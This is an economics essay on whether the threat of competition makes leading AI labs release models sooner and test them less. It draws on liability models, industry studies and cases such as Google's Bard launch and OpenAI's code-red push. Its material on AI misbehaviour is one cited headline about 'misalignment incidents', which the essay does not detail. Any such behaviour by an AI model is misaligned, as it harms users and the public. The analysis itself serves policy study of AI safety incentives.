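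In their more general analysis, where liability equals one period's profit, a higher chance that a model is unsafe moves the labs from rushing towards waiting for each other. If that chance is above about 73%, neither lab releases early, whether or not they compete. A larger first-mover advantage moves the labs back towards rushing, but it can't produce an outright rush if the chance is above two thirds.

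Learning from a rival's release probably helps most with flaws that show up quickly in ordinary use. A trouble-free first month is much weaker evidence about whether criminals will eventually find a way to misuse the model. A leader can wait for its challenger to release first only if the challenger has a similar model ready, so the motive to wait is weakest for a lab that is well ahead.

### Who gains from lower prices and who bears the cost of haste

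Economists usually welcome the threat of entry when it holds down prices. A leader that charges less to discourage a challenger gives some of its profit to its customers. They gain even if the challenger never arrives, and the lower price doesn't normally harm anyone else.

An earlier release benefits customers too, but skipping tests may harm people who have never used the model. For example, a hospital can suffer a cyberattack planned with the help of a competitor's chatbot. Neither the lab nor its customers have to consider that harm when they decide how soon they want the next model, so pressure to release sooner can go too far in a way that pressure to cut prices usually doesn't.

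Choi and colleagues work out how much of the harm a sole developer should pay for. Let D be the total harm that an unsafe model causes and C the benefit that a safe one gives to customers in each period, on top of the lab's profit of 1. The lab chooses the best time for society if

L = D ÷ (1 + C).

For example, if customers gain as much as the lab does, C is 1, and the lab should pay for half the harm. If it pays for less, it will release some models too early. If it pays for all the harm, it will be too cautious, because it will receive only half the benefit of a safe model.

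Suppose the total harm is 20. The right liability for a sole developer is then 10, as in the earlier example. At that level, a lab without a rival tests, as society would want, but two labs with k at 0.7 still rush. Rushing lowers the two labs' combined payoff by 0.1 and society's payoff by 0.2.

A higher liability could stop them. With a perfect test, a sole developer tests if liability is above 9. With a challenger and k at 0.7, both labs testing becomes a possible equilibrium only when liability is above 10.7, and the only equilibrium when it is above 12.4. In this example, the threat of entry raises the liability needed to guarantee testing by more than a third, from 9 to 12.4.

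Courts may not be able to impose such a liability. Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear whether existing law fits general-purpose AI. It is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the companies that build on its model and the people who use it. A lab also can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would already bankrupt it, a larger bill doesn't change what it expects to pay, so L stays too low however large D becomes.

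### Whether customers punish unsafe products

A serious objection to this argument is that unsafe products are bad for business. A company that loses its files because of an AI agent's mistake will look for another supplier, and a strong challenger gives it an alternative. On this view, the threat of entry should make a leader test more.

Good evidence supports the objection for harms to customers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 40 cases between 2001 and 2011 in which British regulators penalised companies, most of them financial firms. The regulators usually announced each case only once, at its end, so the share price reacted to the offence and the penalty together.

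| Who suffered from the misconduct | Cases | Average change in share price | Average fine (% of company's value) | Average compensation (% of company's value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% |

When customers or investors suffered, companies lost far more value than the fines and compensation could explain. Armour and colleagues attribute the rest to damaged reputation. When the misconduct harmed others, for example through weak checks against money laundering, the share price did not change significantly, even though the average fine was larger. Fourteen cases are not many, and the fall in share price after harm to customers and investors shrinks to 1.32% in a sample of 80 that includes less clear-cut announcements. But the two groups still differ after allowing for the size of the company and the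 penalty.

Pollution seems to follow the same pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss can have come from customers leaving.

For AI, this suggests that competition protects testing for faults that customers notice and suffer themselves, such as leaked data, broken code and unreliable agents. It does much less to protect testing for harms to other people, such as fraud, cyberattacks and faked intimate images. Some customers may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards, because it refuses fewer of their requests.

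The two kinds of harm overlap somewhat. A bank may demand more careful testing because it worries that a victim will sue it over something its AI supplier's model did. A large enough catastrophe would also hurt customers along with everyone else. But each customer's purchase hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so a buyer who fears one still has little reason to pay more for the slower, safer lab's model.

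Even where customers punish a lab for an unsafe product, they may do it too late to affect how much the lab tests. In Choi and colleagues' model, a lab that releases an unsafe product has to leave the market, and a safe rival takes all its customers. That is about as harsh as commercial punishment gets, but the two labs still rush when k is 0.7. To change that decision, customers would have to reward a lab for testing before anything goes wrong, which they can't do without knowing how much testing it has done.

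## How firms in other industries respond to threatened entry

To learn whether a threat of entry makes a leading firm hurry, researchers have to compare a threatened leader with a similar one that has no challenger. This is difficult because challengers tend to choose markets where demand is growing or the leader is weak, and a leader in such a market might have behaved unusually anyway. The most convincing studies use threats that arise for reasons unrelated to these conditions, such as a change in the law.

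### Investing before the challenger arrives

From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, US cable television companies spent billions of dollars upgrading their systems from one-way to two-way, so that signals could also travel back from customers' homes. Cities that owned an electric utility could enter the cable business more easily than most. In *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable TV Markets*, Seamans found that cable companies upgraded 20% faster on average in these cities.

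The effect disappeared when a state passed a law restricting a city's ability to build and run a cable system. Because the law removed the threat of entry but left the city's utility in place, other differences between cities with and without utilities are unlikely to explain the effect. This is unusually good evidence that a threat alone can make a leading firm move faster.

The published version of the study, Seamans' *Fighting City Hall* (2012), covers more than 3,000 cable systems. It also finds that the threatened companies, though they upgraded sooner, were then slower to offer the new products the upgrade made possible. This suggests that they upgraded mainly to discourage the city from entering. Customers didn't necessarily get anything new any earlier. A leading AI lab that trained a strong model early and held it back would be doing much the same.

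Cable companies also responded more strongly to threatened entry by cities than by private challengers. Seamans attributes this to the different aims of public and private firms. If that is right, the result may overstate how strongly a leading AI lab would respond to an ordinary commercial rival. A challenger that gives away its models' weights might be a closer parallel to a city.

Later research on internet access suggests the opposite. Landgraf (2020) also compared cities with and without an electric utility, and found that private providers offered *lower* maximum speeds where the city could enter. Again, the effect disappeared in states that made it hard for cities to enter. Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*, estimated a model of private and public firms' decisions and used it to simulate a ban on public entry. Cities discouraged more private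 investment in fibre-optic networks than they prompted from firms trying to preempt them. The ban would raise private firms' profits by $23 billion over ten years, but cost consumers and cities $27 billion.

These results are easier to reconcile if the leader's response depends on whether it can still keep the challenger out. An early upgrade is worth paying for if it makes the city drop its plans, but may not be if the city will build a network anyway. Wilson's estimate also includes the effect of cities that did enter, so it doesn't measure the effect of threats alone.

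Airlines give researchers a clearer date for the start of a threat. Once Southwest, a low-cost airline, flies from both ends of a route, it becomes much more likely to start flying between them. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) reports that the economists Goolsbee and Syverson studied this situation and concluded that established airlines cut their fares before Southwest entered but didn't change their capacity. Later studies, with data up to 2014, produced conflicting evidence.

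If Southwest never comes, an airline can also reverse its changes fairly easily by raising fares again or moving aircraft to another route. A lab can't get back the money it has spent on training a model. The cable upgrades were expensive and hard to reverse, so they are a better guide to how a threat might affect a lab's pace.

### Research spending and innovation under threat

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied why some British firms seemed to do better when foreign competitors arrived while others did worse. They followed 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's employment in plants that foreign firms had just opened. As a rough gauge of each industry's distance from the technological frontier, they used how far its output per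 worker was behind that of its US counterpart.

The effect of entry depended on that distance. When the entry rate rose by half a percentage point, which is a typical variation in the data, British firms' productivity growth changed in the following period by these amounts:

| British industry's position | Change in annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Close to the US frontier | +2.0 percentage points |
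| At the median distance | +0.7 points |
| Far behind | −0.6 points |

These effects are large, given that productivity was growing by only about 1% a year. Patents followed the same pattern in a separate sample of 174 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, so the established firms seem to have been inventing more, not just copying the newcomers.

Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern by whether innovation would help the threatened firm survive. A firm near the frontier can survive a strong entrant by improving its technology, so the threat gives it an extra reason to innovate. A firm far behind would probably lose even if its research succeeded, so the threat makes that research less worthwhile.

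Foreign firms might have chosen to enter industries where they expected British rivals to do badly, so the researchers used changes in entry that resulted from policy: the European Single Market, the Thatcher government's privatisations, and interventions by the British competition authority. The pattern held whether they used the European reforms, the British ones or both.

By this account, the threat of entry should make a leading AI lab speed up, since the lab is at the frontier by definition. Two further results support applying the study to leaders. The main effects were stronger among firms more likely to be leaders in their industries. New British-owned entrants, which were mostly small and less advanced, had no detectable effect, which suggests that incumbents respond only to technologically advanced challengers.

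But the study uses past entry as a proxy for the threat of entry, because nobody can observe a threat directly. A British firm that had just lost customers to a new American plant may have been responding to that loss rather than to the threat of further entry. The study also measures distance for whole industries, so it can't show how a leader's response changes as one challenger gets closer.

Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft (2014), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Innovation by Leaders*, measured the threat of entry more directly, using a 2005 survey in which 1,857 German manufacturers rated how strongly they agreed that new competitors highly threatened their market position. The researchers counted a firm as a leader if it described itself as larger than its main competitors, as 8% did. They then compared research spending as a share of sales, controlling for firm size, industry and past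 patents.

In the paper's estimates, firms that weren't leaders and felt no threat of entry would spend 0.81% of sales on research, while similar firms under a strong threat would spend only 0.42%. Leaders under a strong threat would spend 0.78%, almost twice as much as non-leaders under a strong threat. According to the paper's abstract, the threat of entry increases leaders' research.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Leaders and followers spent about the same when there was no threat, so an unthreatened leader would also have spent roughly 0.8%. The threat therefore left the leader's spending almost unchanged and halved everyone else's. In a footnote, Czarnitzki and colleagues report that a threatened leader's spending doesn't differ significantly from an unthreatened firm's. In their most complete regression, each step up the four-point threat scale lowers a follower's research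 by 0.273 on the regression's scale, but being a leader offsets 0.270 of that. In the other three regressions that separate leaders from followers, the net effect on leaders is also zero or negative.

The study is good evidence that threatened leaders work harder than other threatened firms, but it gives no sign that the threat makes them work harder. Neglecting research may also make a firm feel more threatened. Testing found no sign of this, but the data come from a single survey, which can't follow the same leader before and after a challenger appears.

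The British and German results may differ because the firms faced different kinds of threat. A German manufacturer could report a strong threat from a firm with cheap labour and an ordinary product, which more research would do little to counter. The British effect came from foreign firms that were probably at the technological frontier. AI challengers mostly resemble these foreign firms, although a lab that copies last year's models and sells them cheaply is closer to the competitor with cheap labour.

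### How an old product can slow a leader down

None of these studies separates the leader's motives. A company that hesitates over a new product may be protecting an old one, or it may find the new one unusually expensive to develop. Economists can try to tell these motives apart by building a mathematical model of the industry and finding the costs that best reproduce what the firms did. They then rerun the model with one motive removed.

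Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that new entrants were much more likely than established firms to adopt a new format, such as the 3.5-inch drive that replaced the 5.25-inch one. An established firm's 3.5-inch drive took some sales from its own 5.25-inch drive, but adopting the format early might keep entrants out, and experience with the old drives could make the new ones cheaper to develop.

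Igami found that established firms were slower than entrants to introduce new drives, even though they had a large cost advantage and a strong motive to preempt entrants. Loss of sales on their old drives, an example of the replacement effect, explained at least 51% of the delay and outweighed both the cost advantage and the motive to preempt.

The 51% figure measures why established firms were slower than entrants, not how a challenger changes a leader's pace. The strong preemption motive is evidence on the second question. It gave established firms a reason to adopt the new format sooner, which they would have lacked if nobody else could enter, so without the threat they would presumably have taken even longer. Disk drives are therefore a plausible real case of challengers speeding up a leader that still moves more slowly than they do.

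Igami and Uetake (2016) later studied the same industry as mergers reduced it from a dozen global firms to three. They found that more rivals raise innovation up to a point and then make little further difference, a relationship they call "plateau-shaped." Their study covers rivals already in the market, but the pattern resembles the result from Reinganum's model, where the first weak challenger affects the leader more than a later increase in that challenger's strength.

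### Why Intel might have innovated faster without AMD

Intel led the market for personal computer processors for decades, and AMD was its only serious rival. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models this market and simulates it without AMD. In that simulation, processors improve 4.2% faster, but prices are higher and consumers are $12 billion a year worse off.

This comparison suits the question because it looks at the same leader with and without its challenger. The result seems to contradict common sense and most of the theory, but it makes more sense given that a processor is a durable good, which keeps working for years after its owner has paid for it.

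In Goettler and Gordon's model, many sales come from people replacing an older processor. A monopolist that stopped improving its processors would soon run short of buyers, because most people would already own one that was just as good. It therefore has a reason to innovate even without rivals, since its new processors compete with the ones it has already sold.

This also changes what a challenger can take away. Suppose a customer has paid $300 for a processor that never wears out, and a better one would be worth $100 more to that customer. Now compare a lab whose customer will pay $300 in subscriptions over the same period, or $400 if the lab improves its model. If a challenger releases the better product first, it wins the customer completely. (The figures are invented, and leave out research costs.)

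| What the leader will earn from this customer | Processor already sold | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves the product | $0 | $300 |
| The leader improves it | $100 | $400 |
| The challenger improves it first | $0 | $0 |
| Value of improving it, without a challenger | $100 | $100 |
| Value of improving it first, with a challenger | $100 | $400 |

The processor company already has its $300, and no challenger can take it. A challenger threatens only the $100 from the upgrade, which the company would miss anyway if it did nothing, so the threat gives it no extra reason to innovate. If both companies end up with the better processor, competition will push the price of the upgrade below $100, so a rival can make improvement less profitable. By contrast, the subscription business could still lose its $300, so the threat makes improvement four times as valuable to it.

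Real processors wear out and new customers keep arriving, so Intel had some continuing sales to protect. This may help explain why the estimated difference is only 4.2%. The study supports the claim that AMD made no difference to Intel's pace almost as well as it supports the claim that AMD slowed Intel down.

AI labs sell access by the month or by the token, so a challenger could take most of their income. A customer who stops paying loses the use of the model. In this respect, a leading lab is in nearly the opposite position to Intel, and the argument that competition slows the leader down mostly doesn't apply.

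Open-weight models are an exception. They are durable goods, like processors, because anyone who has downloaded one can use it indefinitely for the cost of running it. A leading lab therefore has to keep improving to offer something clearly better than the models people already have. Challengers created this reason to improve, but it would remain even if every other lab closed.

Goettler and Gordon also found that their result reverses, and competition increases innovation, if the market is growing fast or if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The AI market is growing fast, but its buyers vary. A company using AI for chip design may pay almost anything for the best model, while one using it to sort customer emails will probably choose a cheap one. Overall, the study is weak evidence that a challenger would slow a leading AI lab down.

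### What happens to quality

A threatened leader may save time or money by letting quality decline. Prince and Simon (2015), in *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, studied airlines' punctuality under the same kind of threat from Southwest that the studies of fares used. The established airlines became less punctual both when Southwest threatened to enter their routes and when it entered them.

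A study of airline delays covered 275 cases of entry or threatened entry between 1993 and 2005 (Los Angeles Times, *Study finds that competition may lead to more airline delays*, 2013). In the first year after Southwest entered a route, the share of the other airlines' flights that were at least 15 minutes late rose from 18% (Mother Jones, *Chart of the Day*, 2013) by 3.2 percentage points (Dawn, 2014), or about one more late flight in every thirty.

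In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, the researchers say that punctuality began to worsen before Southwest threatened the route, which makes the cause harder to identify. Established airlines may have expected Southwest to enter, since a new airline has to arrange for gates and staff. But something else could have caused both the delays and Southwest's arrival. For example, a growing regional economy would make airports busier and also attract new airlines.

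Prince and Simon consider two explanations for the airlines' worsening punctuality. The airlines may have cut costs to prepare for a price war, or they may have stopped trying to compete with Southwest on punctuality, where it was very strong. The evidence didn't settle which explanation was right, but punctuality worsened only when the challenger was a low-cost airline. If the reason was cost-cutting, a leading AI lab would have more reason to cut spending on testing when its challenger is cheap than when its challenger is more capable.

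The airline study is a reason not to rely too heavily on competition to prevent faults that customers notice, such as late flights. The British evidence on companies' share prices suggested that competition should protect this kind of quality, because customers punish the faults they suffer themselves. But if a challenger is winning customers on price, the leader may decide that customers will accept slightly worse service.

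Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies* describes a study by Gil and Kim of seven major airlines and 7,762 markets. When a low-cost or newly merged airline entered a market, the established airlines added flights and had fewer delays and cancellations. This contradicts Prince and Simon's finding about what happens after entry, and leaves real doubt about whether competition makes airlines more or less punctual. It doesn't contradict the finding about threats, because the airlines were responding to actual entry.

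### Racing to publish

The best evidence that competition makes people trade quality for speed comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores. With these scores, researchers can compare hurried work with careful work objectively, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

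Hill and Stein model a scientist deciding how long to let a project mature. More time improves the result but gives rivals longer to publish first. Projects with the greatest scientific potential attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects, and that these will be the lowest in quality.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that protein structures that looked more promising at the start drew more competition, took less time to complete and scored lower for quality. They estimate that improving these low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971.

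Competition probably accounts for at least some of the loss in quality. Important proteins may also be harder to work on, but Hill and Stein found that the link between promise and poor quality was weaker among scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. The same promising structures should be just as difficult for these scientists, so difficulty can't easily explain the difference.

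A team usually hurries because another team might publish first, before it has lost anything, so its behavior is a response to threatened entry. Its decision about when to publish also closely resembles an AI lab's decision about how long to test a model, since the main work is already done in both cases. If AI labs behave similarly, they will test least carefully when a new capability is most valuable, which may also be when testing matters most.

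The scientists rushed even though the penalty for coming second was moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams beaten to publication were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though they got less attention. Losing also made a team nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, according to iSchools. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' model of AI releases, a moderate advantage from being first was enough to make both labs skip their tests.

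Structural biologists seem to have feared competition more than they needed to. Hill and Stein surveyed 877 of them, who on average put the chance of being beaten to publication at 27%. iSchools reports that the biologists significantly overestimated both that chance and how much being beaten would harm them. A leader responds to the threat it perceives, so an AI lab that overestimates how close its challengers are may rush without good reason. Such mistakes are likely because labs keep their unreleased models secret.

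But the teams in these races are competing for credit for a discovery, and none of them is a leader defending a business. The study shows that the threat of losing a race can reduce quality, but it doesn't show whether an established firm would respond more or less strongly than its challengers.

### Threats, actual rivals and safety

The studies differ in two ways that matter for AI: whether the challenger had already entered, and what the researchers measured.

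| Study | Threat or actual rival | Measure | With the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamans, cable | Threat | Pace of upgrades | Faster |
| Landgraf, internet access | Threat | Quality (top speed) | Lower |
| Wilson, fibre networks | Both | Investment | Lower overall |
| Aghion and colleagues, Britain | Actual entry, used to represent threat | Productivity and patents | Higher near the frontier, lower far behind |
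| Czarnitzki and colleagues, Germany | Threat, as firms perceived it | Research spending | No clear change for leaders |
| Igami, disk drives | Both | Timing of a new product | Probably earlier |
| Goettler and Gordon, processors | Actual rival | Pace of improvement | Slightly slower |
| Prince and Simon, airlines | Both | Quality (punctuality) | Lower |
| Gil and Kim, airlines | Actual rival | Quality (punctuality and cancellations) | Higher |
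| Hill and Stein, biology | Threat | Pace and quality | Faster and lower |

The cable study deserves the most weight on whether a threat changes a leader's pace, because it isolates the threat and examines an expensive technical decision. The British study comes next, since it measures the threat less directly but covers many industries and real innovation near the frontier. Both suggest that a threat makes the leader move faster, at least when the challenger is strong and the leader has a realistic chance of staying ahead.

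None of these studies measures safety. Airlines come closest to being a dangerous industry, but Prince and Simon counted late arrivals, and an airline can run late because it is being careful. Hill and Stein studied rushed work that came out worse, which is relevant to AI testing, but that work did not put the public at risk. A poor protein structure may mislead other scientists, who can eventually correct it.

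## Whether leading AI labs have released sooner under threat

The evidence on whether a threat makes leading AI labs release sooner comes mostly from a few cases where reporters learned what a lab had planned and why it changed its plans. Economists who study airlines or cable companies can compare hundreds of markets, some with a challenger and some without, but AI has only a handful of leading labs, and all of them have challengers.

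### What would count as a response

A challenger has brought a release forward if the lab would otherwise have released the model later. Nobody can observe that later date, but three facts together would make it believable:

- The lab had planned to release the model later, or not at all.
- People at the lab gave the challenger as the reason, ideally in documents from the time.
- The date has no ordinary explanation, such as a jump in capability or a launch event fixed long in advance.

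An earlier release date doesn't by itself show that a lab was responding to the threat of entry. In September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that the company had moved some launches forward by about six months, from the middle of 2027 to its next developer conference. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes his explanation that staff had become much more productive by using GPT-6 Astra before its release.

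Labs also raise money often, and a strong new model may impress investors. Rivalry between the United States and China gives labs another reason to hurry, and it would remain even if each country had only one lab. Governments can also delay releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview that it limited to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. What Anthropic or Google was doing in July therefore probably doesn't explain the release date.

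### Google and ChatGPT

In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but offered the public only restricted demonstrations. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google still had no comparable consumer product, although its researchers had done much of the work that such systems depend on.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. It reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red", or emergency, in December 2022 and became more willing to take risks. Employees said the leaders believed the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

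That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for its AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Employees who tried it before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and that its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public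 shortly afterwards.

Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. According to Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, she also argued that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations didn't usually go through the same steps. An anonymous source at Google rejected that explanation in crude terms.

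Some of the employees who criticised the launch had reason to be bitter, since they worked on ethics and said that managers had told them not to get in the way. Others thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. But the two sides mostly agree that reviewers raised concerns and that senior leaders knew of them and went ahead with the launch.

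This is good evidence that a challenger made Google release sooner. Google's earlier policy was to hold back, and the code red is a documented reason for the change. A jump in capability doesn't explain the timing, because Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, a project nearly two years old. It is harder to say how many months sooner Google released, since it had not previously announced a launch date.

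ChatGPT had already entered the chatbot market, where Google had nothing to lose, but in search, the business Google was defending, entry was still mostly a threat. Goldman (2025) recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. Months later, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices. The threat to search probably mattered more to Google than the actual entry in chatbots.

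### Why Google had held back

The replacement effect is one explanation for why Google did not release a chatbot sooner. Google earns money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves fewer results to advertise beside. Once ChatGPT was available, Google could no longer protect that revenue by holding back its own chatbot.

Employees gave a different explanation. They said Google had been cautious about the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. When product teams asked why the company was slow to market, the answers tended to include its public commitment to ethics. Google had also been embarrassed before, including in 2015, when its Photos service labelled images of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas.

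Products other than search help distinguish the two explanations. A writing assistant in Google Docs takes no advertising revenue from search, so the replacement effect gives Google no reason to withhold one. Yet Google announced generative AI for Docs, Slides and its cloud service only after the code red. Before then, one former employee said, even Google's own engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models. Caution and bureaucracy can explain that, but a wish to protect search revenue can't.

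For the chatbot itself, the replacement effect may still have mattered a good deal. Most of the employees who spoke to reporters were not the executives who would have weighed the harm to the search business, and a company is more likely to tell its staff that it is being responsible than that it is protecting its advertising revenue. Like the replacement effect, reputational caution is stronger in a firm that already has a valuable business, and OpenAI had far less to lose from a chatbot that gave foolish answers.

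Caution seems to explain why Google held back releases so widely, and the replacement effect probably explains part of why it held back a product that would compete with its own search engine. Arrow's theory covers only the replacement effect. If a challenger can also make a leader less cautious about harm, the threat of entry may speed up releases even at a lab with no old product to protect.

### OpenAI and Gemini 3

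Three years later, OpenAI had a popular product to defend. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which topped several industry leaderboards. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising.

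Four days later, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to December 9 (Sun, 2025). OpenAI released it on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

Simo's statement and The Verge's report are compatible. OpenAI could not have trained and prepared a new model in the ten days after Altman's memo, so GPT-5.2 must have been nearly finished by then, but Gemini 3 might still have changed the release date. If OpenAI had planned to release the model by the end of December, it did so at most twenty days early. Even that change is uncertain, because the earlier plan was reported by unnamed sources, and OpenAI's dates often move for other reasons, such as development problems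 or a shortage of server capacity.

The memo is better evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities than that it increased its total research effort. Altman moved people from agents and advertising to ChatGPT, and delaying the work on agents may have slowed OpenAI's progress on some capabilities. A threat can therefore make a lab speed up work on the threatened product while slowing other work, so counting only releases of the flagship model would overestimate the overall speed-up.

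Altman also seems to have overestimated the danger. Gemini 3 affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. He responded to the threat he perceived, as did the structural biologists who overestimated their chance of being beaten to publication.

Google and OpenAI both had established chatbots by then, so this was rivalry between incumbents. It resembles threatened entry in one way, because Altman was worried about losing users OpenAI still had.

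| Case | Earlier plan | Reason given | Date hard to explain otherwise? | Kind of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google opens Bard, March 2023 | To hold back, with no known date | ChatGPT | Yes | Actual entry in chatbots, threatened entry in search |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Later in December, according to unnamed sources | Gemini 3, though OpenAI denied a direct link | Only by two or three weeks | Rivalry between incumbents |
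| OpenAI moves launches forward, September 2026 | Mid-2027 | Better research tools | No | None shown |

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, though he didn't name them or give dates.

### Whether releases have come closer together

If challengers make leading labs hurry, releases might come closer together as competition gets stronger. OpenAI's releases have come closer together. The table lists its main general-purpose models and leaves out smaller and specialised ones, as well as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1, which came between larger releases.

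| OpenAI model | Release | Weeks since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 27 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8 |
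| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 10 |

The average interval between OpenAI's releases fell from 25 weeks in the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to about 10 weeks after GPT-5.2. Anthropic's releases have also sped up. Claude 3 came eight months after Claude 2 in 2023–24, but Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5 in the winter of 2025–26.

Google released its whole-numbered generations, Gemini 1 to Gemini 4, about a year apart, in December 2023, December 2024, November 2025 and October 2026. It also released other versions in between, so its pace depends on which releases one counts. Any such count partly reflects how Google names its models, because a company chooses its own version numbers.

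Shorter intervals between releases don't show that labs are responding to challengers, because a lab that releases a model after each improvement of a given size will release more often whenever capability rises faster, even with no rivals. The evaluation group METR measures capability by the longest software tasks a model can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. At those values, task length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and slightly faster than every four months between o1 and GPT-5. So at least up to 2025, OpenAI was not just dividing the same progress into smaller releases, though the figures don't show what caused the faster progress.

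Releases that come within days of a rival's may be coincidences, although they look more suspicious. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, during a run of cheaper models that Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) describes as a race. But if two labs each release a model every ten weeks and ignore each other, about one release in five will fall within a week of the other lab's. Such coincidences are even more common when smaller models are included. A lab that does time its release to match a rival's can only move a model that is already close to ready, so the rival may shift the announcement by some days but hardly changes the research.

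A stronger test would compare labs facing different degrees of threat at the same time. If the lab with the closest challenger shortened the intervals between its releases more than the others did, better research tools would be a less convincing explanation, because every lab has them. But the leading labs all faced strong challengers during the period when intervals shortened most, and there are too few leading labs to expect a clear result.

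### Why release dates may understate the pace

A lab can speed up its research without releasing models sooner, and outsiders mostly can't see the work that comes before a release. Suppose a lab finishes one model in January and releases it in February. At its old pace, it would finish the next in July and release it in August. If a challenger makes it work twice as fast, it would finish the next model in April, but it might use the model internally for four months and still release it in August. The public would see six months between releases in both cases, although the research took half as long in the second.

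A delay alone can hide a faster pace of development only if it keeps growing. If the lab always waited four months, it would soon be releasing models as fast as it developed them. But if it also skipped some releases, even a constant delay would hide part of the speed-up.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence on this gap. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on performance and computing power. They measured Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

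Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Brinton used METR's chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* to calculate that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five index points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026.

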